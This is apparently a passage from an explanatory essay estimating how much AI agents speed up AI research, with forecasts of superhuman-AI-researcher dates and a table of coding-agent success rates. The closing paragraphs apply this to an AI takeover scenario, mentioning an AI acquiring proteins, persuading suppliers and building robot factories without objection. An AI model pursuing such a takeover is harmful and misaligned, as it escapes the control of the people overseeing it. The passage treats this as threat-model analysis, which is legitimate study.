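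A speedup of 1.7 requires an f of at least 0.41. We can infer little from this minimum about how large the speedup could become, because today's AIs still can't do much of the work. If better AIs raised the speedup to 5, f would have to be at least 0.8. If the speedup stopped rising while the AIs kept improving, that would be a sign that the remaining work consisted of some kind of waiting.

The forecasts also differ on timing. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Some of these leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates may be too late. But one relies on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too optimistic.

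### Good at watching, worse at building

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The rates still vary by task. Those below are from October, with March rates included where EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives them.

| Task | March | October |
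|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | Not given | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | Not given | 25% |

Suppose a project consists of equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, that successful agents take no time, and that people redo every failed task from the beginning. People then do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the coding, or 48% of the original work, so the project goes about 2.1 times faster. If the agents became perfect at monitoring, the speedup would rise only to about 2.7, because most of the remaining work is coding. This is close to Newman's original worry, and it applies to present-day AI, which is well short of the milestones in *AI 2027*.

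The gap between the tasks may not last. Success on the longer tasks almost tripled in seven months, and agents may already do some kinds of coding well even though the average is 25%. But in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) warned that AI research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind measures like these.

A success rate also doesn't measure a share of time. An agent that monitors a 60-day training run perfectly frees up a lot of a researcher's attention, but the run still takes 60 days. If the researcher has nothing else to do until it ends, f for that stage is zero however well the agent performs. METR's index has a similar limitation. It measures how quickly test scores rise, and most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, which a first attempt to build a new kind of machine rarely has.

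These measurements therefore can't establish what share of a takeover plan is physical. They come from companies whose researchers already have their computers and can work openly, so they leave out the time an AI would need to get a working protein from a laboratory, persuade a supplier to sell it equipment, or build a robot factory without anyone objecting. They are still relevant to when an AI might become capable enough to begin the plan.

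If superintelligence arrived five months sooner than in *AI 2027*, its takeover wouldn't necessarily finish five months sooner, because it would have fewer robots and factories to work with. If robot production were doubling every year, for example, output would be about a quarter lower, and the AI would have to spend some of the five months catching up.
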